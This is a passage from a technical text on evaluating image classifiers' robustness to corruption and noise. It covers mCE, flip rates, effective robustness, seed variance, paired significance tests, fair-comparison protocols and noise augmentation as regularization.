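The share of accuracy retained also depends on how often a random guess is right. On a task with two equally common classes, a network that falls from 95% accuracy to guessing still retains 53% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 50% chance level from both accuracies before dividing corrects this. If A and B were two-class networks, their corrected shares would be 44% and 51%. With 1,000 classes, the correction makes almost no difference.

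### Corruption error and relative corruption error

A network's results on ImageNet-C form 15 short curves of five severities each. Hendrycks and Dietterich combine them by comparing the network with AlexNet. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error of network *f* under corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

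The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these 15 ratios, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error averages 88.6% over the five severities and ResNet-50's averages about 71%, so ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80 for this noise type.

Because mCE compares total errors, a network can improve its score just by making fewer mistakes on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts clean error first:

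$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

Relative corruption error is the rise in a model's error, in percentage points, divided by the rise in AlexNet's and expressed as a percentage. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by 47 points and AlexNet's by 45, which gives ResNet-50 a score of 104. The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruption types.

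The table gives some of the results from 2019. The networks are now mainly of historical interest, but their results show how the two scores diverge.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
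| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by 23 points while relative mCE rose by 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the improvement under corruption came mostly from better clean accuracy and that robustness had barely changed.

That conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the absolute drop in accuracy. The published figures imply that AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% on clean images to an average of 21.1% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 39.0%. The drops are 35 and 37 points, so ResNet-50 looks slightly worse, but AlexNet had fewer correct answers to lose. ResNet-50 retains 51% of its accuracy and AlexNet only 37%, so by that measure robustness improved considerably.

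In the lower rows of the table, DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so better clean accuracy cannot explain its advantage. The two ResNeXt networks have both the lowest clean error and a much smaller drop than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that larger networks, and designs that combine features from many layers, are more robust to corruption. But in a later survey of common corruptions, Wang and colleagues found that robustness does not necessarily grow with the size of the network or of its training data, and that the gains from large models are negligible considering the computation they require.

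### AlexNet's errors as weights

The score for each corruption is the network's error divided by AlexNet's, so halving AlexNet's error gives the same score on every corruption. One percentage point of error therefore changes the score more on corruptions that AlexNet handled well.

One point of error affects mCE 1.6 times as much under brightness changes as under impulse noise, because AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise. The imbalance is greater for relative mCE, which divides by the rise in AlexNet's error. That rise is 13.0 points for brightness changes and 48.8 for impulse noise, so a point of error under brightness changes counts 3.8 times as much. A training method could add three points of error under impulse noise for every point it removed under brightness changes and still improve its relative mCE.

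Suppose one method lowers a network's brightness error by 10 points, and another lowers the same network's impulse-noise error by 12 points. The three possible averages improve as follows.

| Method | Plain average error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points less error under brightness changes | 0.67 | 1.18 | 5.13 |
| 12 points less error under impulse noise | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.64 |

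The method that helps against impulse noise has a lower plain average error but does worse on both other scores. The weights that cause this reversal come from an old network's weaknesses, not from how often a camera produces each fault or how much harm a mistake would do.

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, mCE becomes the plain average error, and ResNet-50 would score about 61 instead of 76.7. Changing the baseline can also change the ranking of networks that do well on different types of corruption.

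Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, report the plain average alongside mCE, so readers can see whether the weights matter. They tested a training method that limits how much information a network keeps about each image. On CIFAR-10, strengthening that limit lowered mCE from 61.2 to 52.0. These scores use a different baseline network from ImageNet-C's, so they are not comparable with ImageNet-C scores. Fischer and Alemi also warn against comparing their scores with other published CIFAR-10 results, because they trained on images with altered brightness and contrast, which are two of the test corruptions.

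The unit of mCE can also vary. Wang and colleagues, in their survey, write it as a ratio with the baseline at 1, and describe any network above 1 as less robust than the baseline. But a network can exceed 1 merely because its clean error is higher, even if corruption adds fewer errors than it does for the baseline.

### Flip probability

To measure consistency, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark of image sequences. Each sequence starts with a clean photograph and has more than 30 frames that differ very slightly, for example because the picture gradually rotates. For *m* sequences of *n* frames, the flip probability is

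$$\mathrm{FP}^f=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(i,j)\text{ with }j\ge 2\text{ and }f(x_{i,j})\neq f(x_{i,j-1})}{m(n-1)}$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is frame *j* of sequence *i*. The numerator counts the frames on which the answer differs from the one just before, and the denominator is the total number of such comparisons. Noise needs a different comparison, since each noisy frame is a separate alteration of the clean photograph. For noise sequences the formula compares every frame with the first one, $x_{i,1}$.

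The flip probability depends on which frames are compared. Suppose one network classifies the first frame of a 31-frame sequence correctly, switches to a wrong answer halfway through and keeps it to the end. A second network is wrong on one frame in the middle and right on the other 30. Comparing neighbouring frames gives the first network one flip in 30 comparisons, or 3.3%, and the second network two flips, or 6.7%. Comparing each frame with the first frame gives the first network a flip probability of about 50% and the second 3.3%. A flip probability for a noise sequence therefore means something different from one for a rotating picture.

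The flip rate is a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten kinds of perturbation. Under very faint Gaussian noise, AlexNet's answer differed from its clean answer on 23.7% of frames. ResNet-50's flip rate was 59, or 59% of AlexNet's flip probability, so its answer changed on about 14% of frames. Here too, dividing by AlexNet's result gives the perturbations different weights. AlexNet changed its answer on 30.1% of frames under shot noise but only 4.9% under brightness changes, so an additional flip under brightness changes raises the mean flip rate about six times as much as one under shot noise.

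Networks can rank differently on stability than on accuracy under corruption. VGG-19 is more stable than ResNet-18, with a mean flip rate of 66.9 against 72.8, but its mCE is higher. Two measures of stability can also change in opposite directions. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, improved VGG-19's mean flip rate from 66.9 to 65.1 but worsened its score for how much the five most likely answers change places, from 78.6 to 80.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich state that batch normalisation made VGG-19 less robust to small perturbations, which is true of the top-five score but not of the flip rate.

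### Effective robustness

A fairer way to allow for clean accuracy is to measure how much it normally helps. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, start from two networks much like A and B. One network's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a changed test set, and the other's falls from 90% to 76%. They want to call the first network more robust even though it is slightly less accurate on the changed images.

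Their method takes many networks that had ordinary training and plots accuracy on the changed test set against accuracy on the standard one. The fitted trend β gives the accuracy to expect on the changed images from a network with a given standard accuracy. Effective robustness is the amount by which a network exceeds that expectation:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

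Here acc₁ is standard accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy on the changed test set. Taori and colleagues fit a straight line after converting each accuracy *x* to its logit, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so predicted accuracies stay within that range.

Whether network A or B has the higher effective robustness depends on the slope of the trend. A is 10 points more accurate than B on clean images and 2 points more accurate under the strongest noise. B has the higher effective robustness if ordinary networks gain more than 2 points under that noise when their clean accuracy rises from 85% to 95%, and A does if they gain less.

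Effective robustness uses a measured trend between clean accuracy and accuracy under noise, whereas each simpler score assumes a fixed one. Ranking models by accuracy under noise is reasonable only if higher clean accuracy does not help under noise. Comparing absolute drops is fair if each extra point of clean accuracy normally brings one extra point under noise, and comparing the share of accuracy retained is fair if the two accuracies normally rise in proportion.

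Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks and fitted the trend to the 78 that had standard training. They were mainly interested in natural changes, such as newly collected photographs. On ImageNetV2, which reproduces ImageNet's test set with new photographs, the trend explained almost all the variation between standard networks. Most training methods meant to improve robustness did not put networks clearly above the trend. The main exceptions were some networks trained on far more data, and their advantage was small. One trained on 11,000 classes of images exceeded the trend by 2.1 points, but another trained on 300 million images fell 0.23 points below it.

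A network can exceed the trend and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues found this when they tested adversarially trained networks on sets of similar video frames, scoring each network on its worst frame in each set. These networks exceeded the trend by 6.7 points on average, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than a ResNet-50 without adversarial training. Adversarial training had reduced their clean accuracy so much that the smaller drop did not make up for it.

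To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the treated network's accuracy on the changed images minus the accuracy of the same network without the treatment. A useful method should have positive values on both measures.

Measuring effective robustness requires results from many ordinary networks tested under the same conditions. For random noise, a researcher would have to fit a separate trend for every noise type and severity. A single line may also fit the trend poorly. Taori and colleagues needed two lines for ImageNet-A, whose collectors chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored barely above chance on it, while among more accurate networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose steeply with standard ImageNet accuracy.

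Good results under artificial noise are also weak evidence that a network is robust to other changes. In the same experiments, existing scores for artificial corruptions were at best weak predictors of robustness to natural changes.

### A bound on average error

Levene and Harris propose a score for networks that predict numbers or class probabilities. They add Gaussian noise to each numerical input, with a standard deviation of *σ* times that input's standard deviation. At *σ* = 0.1, the noise is a tenth as large as the input's ordinary variation. They leave categorical inputs such as gender unchanged.

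For each draw of the noise *ε*, they compute the mean squared error over the whole data set:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_\varepsilon=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-\mathrm{NN}(x_i+\varepsilon_i)\big)^2$$

where NN(*x*) is the network's prediction. For classifiers they use a version of the Brier score, which compares the predicted class probabilities with the true class and runs from 0 to 1. They then define the bound *θ* as the smallest value that satisfies

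$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{MSE}_\varepsilon\le\theta\big)\ge1-\alpha$$

With *α* = 0.05, the average error stays at or below *θ* in at least 95% of noise draws. Simulating many draws gives an estimate of *θ*.

The bound applies to the average over the data set and does not limit the error on any single input. Suppose each of 1,000 test images has an independent 10% chance of an error of 1 under noise, and otherwise has an error of 0. The average is close to 0.10 in every draw, and the 95% bound is about 0.116. If instead the same 100 images fail in every draw and the rest never fail, the average and the bound are both exactly 0.10, which is a slightly better score.

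An advantage of this definition is that *θ*, being a quantile, exists even when heavy-tailed noise makes the expected squared error infinite. However, *θ* grows with the size of the data set.

Next, Levene and Harris divide *θ* by the network's error without noise (its clean error) and plot the result against *σ*. A height of 2 on this robustness curve means the bound is twice the clean error. The division removes the units, so curves for death rates and handwritten digits can go on one chart. But it makes a network with a very low clean error look fragile.

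Two of their medical classifiers show how much this matters. At *σ* = 1, the fitted curve reaches about 5.2 for a breast-cancer network but only 1.9 for a heart-disease network. The actual Brier score rises from 0.020 to about 0.105 for the breast-cancer network, and from 0.106 to about 0.205 for the heart-disease network. Under the strongest noise in the experiment, the breast-cancer network is about as good as the heart-disease network with no noise.

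### The robustness index

To compare whole curves, Levene and Harris fit each one with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used for growth:

$$f(\sigma)=d+(a-d)\exp\big(-e^{-b(\sigma-c)}\big)$$

The parameter *d* is the lower limit, *a* is the plateau at very strong noise, *b* sets the steepness, and *c* is the noise level at which the curve rises fastest. The fits are very close over the tested range, with R² above 0.99 on all five data sets.

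Some of the plateaus, however, lie far outside that range. For a network that predicts cancer deaths, the fitted plateau is 242 times the clean error, but the curve has reached only about 93 times the clean error at *σ* = 1, where the experiment stops. A close fit up to that point is poor evidence of how the error would change at larger *σ*.

The robustness index uses only the shape of each curve. Levene and Harris subtract *d* and divide by *a* − *d*, so that every curve runs from 0 to 1 regardless of its original height:

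$$f_{\text{norm}}(\sigma)=\exp\big(-e^{-b(\sigma-c)}\big)$$

Each pair of networks is compared by the share of the range from *σ* = 0 to 1 in which one network's rescaled curve lies below the other's. A network's index is the average of these shares over all the other networks, so it also depends on which networks are compared. The best possible index is 1.

The table compares the index with the noise level at which *θ* reaches twice the clean error. MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits.

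| Data set | Robustness index | *σ* at which the bound is twice the clean error | Fitted plateau, relative to clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.99 | 0.055 | 242 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.66 | 0.073 | 93 |
| Breast cancer | 0.40 | 0.303 | 10 |
| Heart disease | 0.28 | not reached by *σ* = 1 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | 0.17 | 0.153 | 31 |

The two measures give nearly opposite rankings. The cancer-deaths network has almost the best possible index, but its error doubles with the least noise. The MNIST network has the worst index, but it takes nearly three times as much noise to double its error.

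The conflict arises because the index discards the height of the curves. At *σ* = 0.153, the cancer-deaths curve has risen only 1.7% of the way to its plateau and the MNIST curve 4.7%, so the cancer-deaths curve is lower after rescaling. But 1.7% of a plateau of 242 is about 4.2, so the cancer-deaths network's error has already quadrupled when MNIST's has doubled. Before rescaling, the fitted cancer-deaths curve is above the MNIST curve at every noise level from 0 to 1, yet the index counts the cancer-deaths network as more robust over about 95% of that range.

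A high index means that most of a network's accuracy loss comes late, however large the total loss is. A higher plateau in the loss can therefore raise the index, even though it means the network loses more accuracy overall.

Levene and Harris decide how much noise is acceptable without relying on the index. For the two regression data sets, cancer deaths and flu vaccination, they recommend the point at which the error doubles. For the classifiers they prefer the "knee", the point of greatest curvature before the steep rise. The knee works badly for the cancer-deaths network because the bound at that point is already 17.6 times the clean error. It also fails for the breast-cancer network when all numerical inputs are noisy, because the fitted knee lies at *σ* = 0, which leaves no acceptable noise.

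The top two places in the ranking are also based on very little data. Each regression data set has only 31 examples, and Levene and Harris tested both networks on the same examples used to train them. Each network has 2,241 weights, so it could fit 31 points very closely. Its error on new data would probably be higher, which would change the denominator for every point on the curve. Levene and Harris describe the two data sets as a proof of concept.

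The cancer-deaths network takes only the calendar year, from 1990 to 2020, as input. The standard deviation of those years is about nine years, so the noise that doubles the error shifts the date by roughly half a year, and *σ* = 1 shifts it by nine years. If death rates changed over that period, even a perfect model would miss the recorded rate when given the wrong year. Part of the curve's rise therefore reflects how fast the death rate changed rather than a fault in the network.

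The flu data have a similar problem. They cover 31 countries in one year, and the network's only input is an ordered index, apparently the country's position in a list. Adding noise to that input would only change which country it refers to.

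## When is a difference between two training methods real?

A difference between two training methods is real if it would probably reappear with new test images, new noise and newly trained networks. A large test set satisfies the first condition, but the variation between training runs can be much larger than the error from the test set. A comparison can also be biased towards one method, and repeating it does not remove that bias.

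Four things vary by chance in these experiments, and each kind of repetition averages out only some of them. The training seed starts the random number generator used in training, so it determines the initial weights and the order of the examples.

| Source of variation | Repetition that averages it out | Repetition that leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Which images are in the test set | More test images | More noise draws or training runs, tested on the same images |
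| Which noise each image receives | Fresh noise draws, or more images with independent noise | More training runs, tested on one stored set of noisy images |
| The training seed | Retraining with new seeds | More test images or noise draws |
| Which labels are swapped | Swapping again and retraining | More training seeds with one fixed set of swapped labels |

### Error from a finite test set

If a network has accuracy *p* on *n* independent test images, the standard error of that accuracy is

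$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A measured accuracy of 70% on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.46 percentage points. If two networks each have about this accuracy on separate sets of 10,000 images, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 0.46, or 0.65 points. By the usual 95% standard, the difference must be at least about 1.3 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

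Testing the same images with more noise draws reduces the standard error less than testing the same number of new images would. Suppose that under a given noise a network always classifies 60% of images correctly, always gets 20% wrong, and is right half the time on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy is 70%. With one noise draw per image, the standard error on 10,000 images is 0.46 percentage points. With ten draws per image it is 0.41, and no number of draws can bring it below 0.40. Treating the 100,000 answers from ten draws as independent would give 0.14, which is too low. Similarly, ImageNet-C's 75 corrupted versions of the validation set contain 3.75 million images but only 50,000 different photographs.

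### Testing both networks on the same noisy images

Researchers can reduce the error considerably by giving both networks identical noisy images. Most images are then easy for both networks or hard for both, and only the images on which one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If the networks disagree in this way on a share *q* of the images and their accuracies differ by *D*, the standard error of the difference is

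$$\sqrt{\frac{q-D^2}{n}}$$

For *q* = 6% and a small *D*, this is about 0.25 points on 10,000 images, compared with 0.65 for separate test sets.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Network B right | Network B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network A right | 6,730 | 330 |
| Network A wrong | 270 | 2,670 |

Network A has an accuracy of 70.6% and network B 70.0%. The paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the 600 images that one network classifies correctly and the other does not. If the networks were equally good, each of these images would be equally likely to be one that A got right or one that B got right. A would then be right on about 300 of them, with a standard deviation of 12. It was right on 330, which is 2.4 standard deviations more, and chance would produce a gap at least that large in either direction about 1.4% of the time. If the two accuracies came from separate test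 sets, chance would produce such a gap about 35% of the time.

Pairing works best when both networks receive the same images with the same noise. In the earlier example with 20% borderline images, a network and an exact copy of it would disagree on 10% of images if each received separately drawn noise. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, avoids this by computing each image's random seed from a fixed number and the image's index, so every model can receive the same noise on a given image while different images still get different noise.

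### When no failures occur

The standard error formula breaks down if a network makes no errors at all, because it then gives zero. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

so no failures in *n* draws still allows a failure rate of up to about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. A thousand draws without a failure are compatible with a rate of 0.3%. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, a tester needs about three million draws.

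In Ford and colleagues' panda test, the label "miniature poodle" appeared in 0.1% of draws. A test with 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of missing an error that rare. The bound on the failure rate also applies only to what the tester sampled. Ten thousand noise draws on one photograph give a bound for that photograph. Spreading them over 10,000 photographs, one draw each, gives a bound on the average rate but may miss a photograph that fails often.

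Comparisons between methods are also weak when failures are rare. Suppose one network fails three times in 1,000 draws and another never fails in the same number. Even if both had the same failure rate, all three failures would fall on the same network a quarter of the time.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

A paired test on images compares two particular networks. To compare the training methods that produced them, researchers have to train several networks with each method, and robustness can vary much more between these networks than clean accuracy does.

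*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 eight times with different seeds, using a method that selects and varies the parts of the network least sensitive to corruption. Clean accuracy on ImageNet stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, about seven times that of clean accuracy. Sampling error on 50,000 photographs is at most about 0.2 points, so most of this variation comes from real differences between the networks. A paired test would easily distinguish the best network from the worst, although the same method produced both.

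Yang and colleagues give only one result for the baseline, 32.9%, against an average of 35.4% for their method. If the baseline varies from seed to seed as much as their method does, a 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0 to 5 points. The gain is probably real, since the method also lowered the average corruption error of more than a dozen other network designs. The same seed variation makes smaller differences hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues chose among six versions of one step in their method by comparing scores that ranged only from 34.9% to 35.6%.

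More training runs let an experiment detect smaller differences. If both methods have a standard deviation of 1.0 point between seeds, their average scores must differ by about 2.3 points to establish a difference at 95% confidence with three runs of each, about 1.5 points with five, and about 1.1 with eight.

The measure that varies most between seeds is a worst-case one. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to classify handwritten digits, changing only the seed. For each of 100 test images, they used a program to look for a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the network's answer. The share of images with a proof averaged 54.3% across the networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy.

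This variation is large partly because the curve is very steep there. As the permitted change per pixel rose from 0.006 to 0.008, the mean share fell from 81.6% to 22.3%. At that slope, a variation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of only about 14% in the networks' tolerance. Two methods are therefore hardest to compare at a severity where accuracy is falling fast, and the severity that causes a fixed loss of accuracy may be a steadier score. Random noise is a milder test than a worst-case proof, so its results could well vary less between seeds.

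Le and Cao also list 11 papers that report gains in proven robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. All these gains are smaller than the largest variation Le and Cao measured. This is a reason to ask for more training runs, but it doesn't show that any particular gain was due to chance, because the seed variation in those experiments may have differed.

A random seed that gives a good score on one test set may or may not do so on another. For clean accuracy, Le and Cao cite work by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one test set did hardly any better on a second, with a correlation of 3%. For proven robustness on handwritten digits, Le and Cao found a correlation above 95% between scores on two halves of their test images, but on photographs of the Martian surface it was as low as 31%. Someone who needs a single robust network can therefore sometimes benefit from training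 several and keeping the best, but the best network's score overstates what the method usually achieves. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and found that it was surprisingly easy to get one that performed much better or worse than average.

Seed variation can also exceed sampling error in language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-item test and variation between training runs about twice as large.

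### What a plus-or-minus figure covers

A small "±" after a score means little unless the paper states what varied between runs. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark of adversarial robustness, ran its attack with four seeds on each of four trained networks, and the scores varied very little. Because the networks were not retrained, this variation reflects only the randomness of the attack.

A new training seed does not necessarily change which labels are swapped. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) use one seed per run to set the swaps, the initial weights and the order of the data, so their standard deviations include variation from all three. If every run uses the same swaps, the result may depend on one lucky or unlucky set of wrong labels. This matters most for small classes. If each label has a 20%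 chance of being swapped, a class of 20 examples has four swapped labels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

Researchers can also pair label-swap experiments by giving every method the same swapped labels within a run and changing the swaps between runs. *Moment-Guided Optimizers for Noisy Deep Learning* (2026) does this to compare optimisers, the rules that update a network's weights. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) stores one file of noisy labels for each combination of dataset, noise type, noise rate and seed.

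| Set of swapped labels | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1% | 69.3% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 72.4% | 71.2% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% | 68.1% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 71.6% | 70.5% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 69.5% | 68.4% | 1.1 |

The average difference is 1.0 point. Its standard error is 0.08 when calculated from the paired differences and 0.88 when the two columns are treated as unrelated. Pairing will usually help less in real experiments, because the methods also respond differently to the same seed.

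### Advantages that repetition does not remove

Repeating an experiment makes the average result more precise, but it does not remove the bias from a set-up that favours one method.

One such advantage is fitting a method to the corruption used in the test. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) add noise inside a small network that classifies clothing images. They shape this noise to match how a particular image change affects the network's internal signals, and by default they test on the same change at the same strength. Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with the fitted noise and 30% without noise. Variation between seeds is unlikely to explain this gap, because they used ten independently trained networks and fresh corrupted data wherever the change was random. But noise fitted to one natural image change gave little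 or no protection against most others, so the 34-point gain depends on knowing the test corruption in advance.

Choosing the best noise strength separately for each test would also make the method look better than it would be against an unknown corruption. Under moderate blur, weaker noise gave 70% accuracy and stronger noise gave 64%, but under one adversarial attack, weaker noise gave 45% and stronger noise gave 55%.

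In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), Rusak, Schneider and colleagues avoid this by tuning on ImageNet-C's four spare corruptions and testing on the other 15. They study methods that adapt a trained network to unlabelled corrupted images. One of these, entropy minimisation, reached an mCE of 51.6 with careful tuning, compared with 53.5 for an earlier published version of the same method. A new method that beat the published figure by one point would therefore still have scored worse than a well-tuned version of the old one.

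Baselines can be much weaker than they need to be. An earlier paper on adaptation reported that its method lowered error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 35.7% to 24.4%. Rusak and colleagues trained a network of the same design with widely used code and got an error of 18.6% without any adaptation.

Tuning can also reverse a ranking. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, compared methods for learning from the labels of crowdworkers, whose errors are not random swaps. On one set of news texts, tuning moved the method that ranked first at default settings down to fifth and raised another from ninth to first. Only three of the 15 earlier studies they reviewed tuned each method separately. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) describes the same problem for robust losses. Researchers usually run competing methods with the settings from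 the original papers, so it is unclear how well those methods would have done if properly tuned. The paper therefore gives every loss the same tuning budget.

The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the network that researchers test, matters especially with swapped labels. Networks often learn the correct patterns first and fit the wrong labels later, so accuracy can rise and then collapse. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three rules for choosing the checkpoint. The table gives test accuracy on tissue-sample images after random swaps of 50% of the training labels. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which selects examples with probably correct labels for the other.

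| Checkpoint | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Highest test accuracy | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Highest accuracy on noisy validation labels | 93.0% | 87.7% |
| Average of the last few epochs | 52.3% | 82.8% |

Co-teaching scores 30 points higher than ordinary training at the end of training, but slightly lower under the other two rules. Those two smaller differences could be due to chance, since there are only three seeds and Co-teaching has a standard deviation of 5.0 points in the middle row. The first rule uses the test labels to choose the network, so it gives an upper limit that can't be relied on in practice.

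Validation data with swapped labels can still identify a good checkpoint. If the swaps choose every wrong class equally often, a network with true accuracy *a* on *k* classes has an expected accuracy against the swapped labels of

$$(1-\eta)\,a+\frac{\eta\,(1-a)}{k-1}$$

Expected accuracy on the noisy validation set rises with true accuracy *a* as long as η is below (*k* − 1)/*k*. With nine classes and η = 0.5, each point of true accuracy adds only 0.44 points to it, so detecting the same difference takes a larger validation set. At η = 0.9, each wrong class is slightly more common than the right one, and choosing checkpoints by noisy validation accuracy favours worse networks. In the benchmark's test at that noise level, one method had an accuracy of 24.5% at its best checkpoint and 2.3% at the one chosen by noisy validation.

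Label Wave, the method in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025), needs no validation labels. It counts the training examples whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next and stops training when that count reaches its first clear minimum. But researchers can still use clean labels earlier, when they choose the stopping rule. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) ranks 16 such rules on half of the test images with five seeds, then evaluates the winner on the other half with five new seeds, so the winner doesn't benefit from lucky images or seeds. However, the paper acknowledges that the ranking used clean labels, which may favour the selected rule.

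A difference in training recipe can change a robustness score more than the method being tested. When Yang and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 for 600 epochs with stronger augmentation, instead of 90 epochs with a basic recipe, its mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 66.5. Their method lowered mCE by 4.3 points with the basic recipe and 5.0 with the longer one. If they had compared their method under the longer recipe with the baseline under the basic one, the gain would have been 15.2 points, most of it from the recipe.

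Horváth and colleagues developed a method that chooses how often the network trains on each example. Under label noise, it beat ordinary training by 2.6 to 9.6 points. When they made the comparison harder for their method by letting ordinary training stop at its best point on the test set, the advantage shrank to between 1.6 and 2.9 points. They also report that another method, DivideMix, matched theirs but took 4.8 times as long.

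### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Before testing, fix the corruption, its severities, the score and the smallest difference that would matter in use.
2. Give all methods the same training data, network and computing time. If that is impossible, report the cost next to the score.
3. Tune every method, including the baseline, with the same number of trials. Use corruptions that are not in the test or, for label swaps, validation data with noisy labels.
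4. Choose checkpoints by the same rule for every method, without test data or clean labels that a user would not have, and report accuracy at the end of training as well.
5. Train each method at least five times, and more often if the difference of interest is small compared with the variation between seeds. For label swaps, draw new swaps for each run and give all methods the same ones within it.
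6. Test all networks on the same noisy images, with independent noise for each image.
7. Report the average difference between methods with a confidence interval across training runs, and state what changed from run to run. Use the paired image test only for claims about two particular networks.
8. If a network never fails in *n* independent draws, report a failure rate of up to 3/*n*.

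## Does training on one kind of input noise protect against others?

Training on one kind of random pixel noise usually protects a network against other kinds of pixel noise. It often does little against blur, fog or reduced contrast, and strong training noise can make a network worse at handling them. In the main comparison available, training on a mix of noises at different strengths gave broader protection than training on any one of them.

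### How noise changes the training loss

Noise augmentation makes a network's output less sensitive to small changes in the input. The mathematics is simplest for a network with a single output *f*(*x*), a target *y* and squared loss. Suppose the noise *ε* has independent entries with mean zero and variance *σ*². If the noise is small, then

$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)^{T}\varepsilon+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{T}H\varepsilon$$

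Here ∇*f* is the gradient, which gives the slope of the output in each input value, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise gives, up to terms of order *σ*²,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big]\approx(f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$$

where tr *H* is the sum of the diagonal entries of *H*.

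The first term is the ordinary loss on clean data, and the second penalizes steep slopes. An image's distance to the decision boundary is roughly its score divided by the slope, so flattening the slopes while keeping the scores the same moves the boundary farther away. For a linear model, which has no curvature, the formula is exact at any noise strength and the penalty is *σ*²‖*w*‖².

The third term depends on the residual *f*(*x*) − *y* and can be negative. Take *f*(*x*) = *x*² at *x* = 1, with *σ* = 0.1. If the target is 1, the residual is zero and the noise adds 0.04 to the loss, all of it from the slope. If the target is 1.5, the third term is −0.01, so the noise adds only 0.03. This is a problem when minimising the formula directly instead of training on noisy inputs, because an optimiser could keep lowering the third term by increasing the curvature.

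*Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that, for training purposes, the penalty reduces to a form that contains only first derivatives and is never negative. For squared loss, this form is a Tikhonov penalty, a standard type that favours smooth functions. The reduction makes sense for a network that fits well, because the best prediction under squared loss is the average target for each input, and positive and negative residuals cancel around that average.

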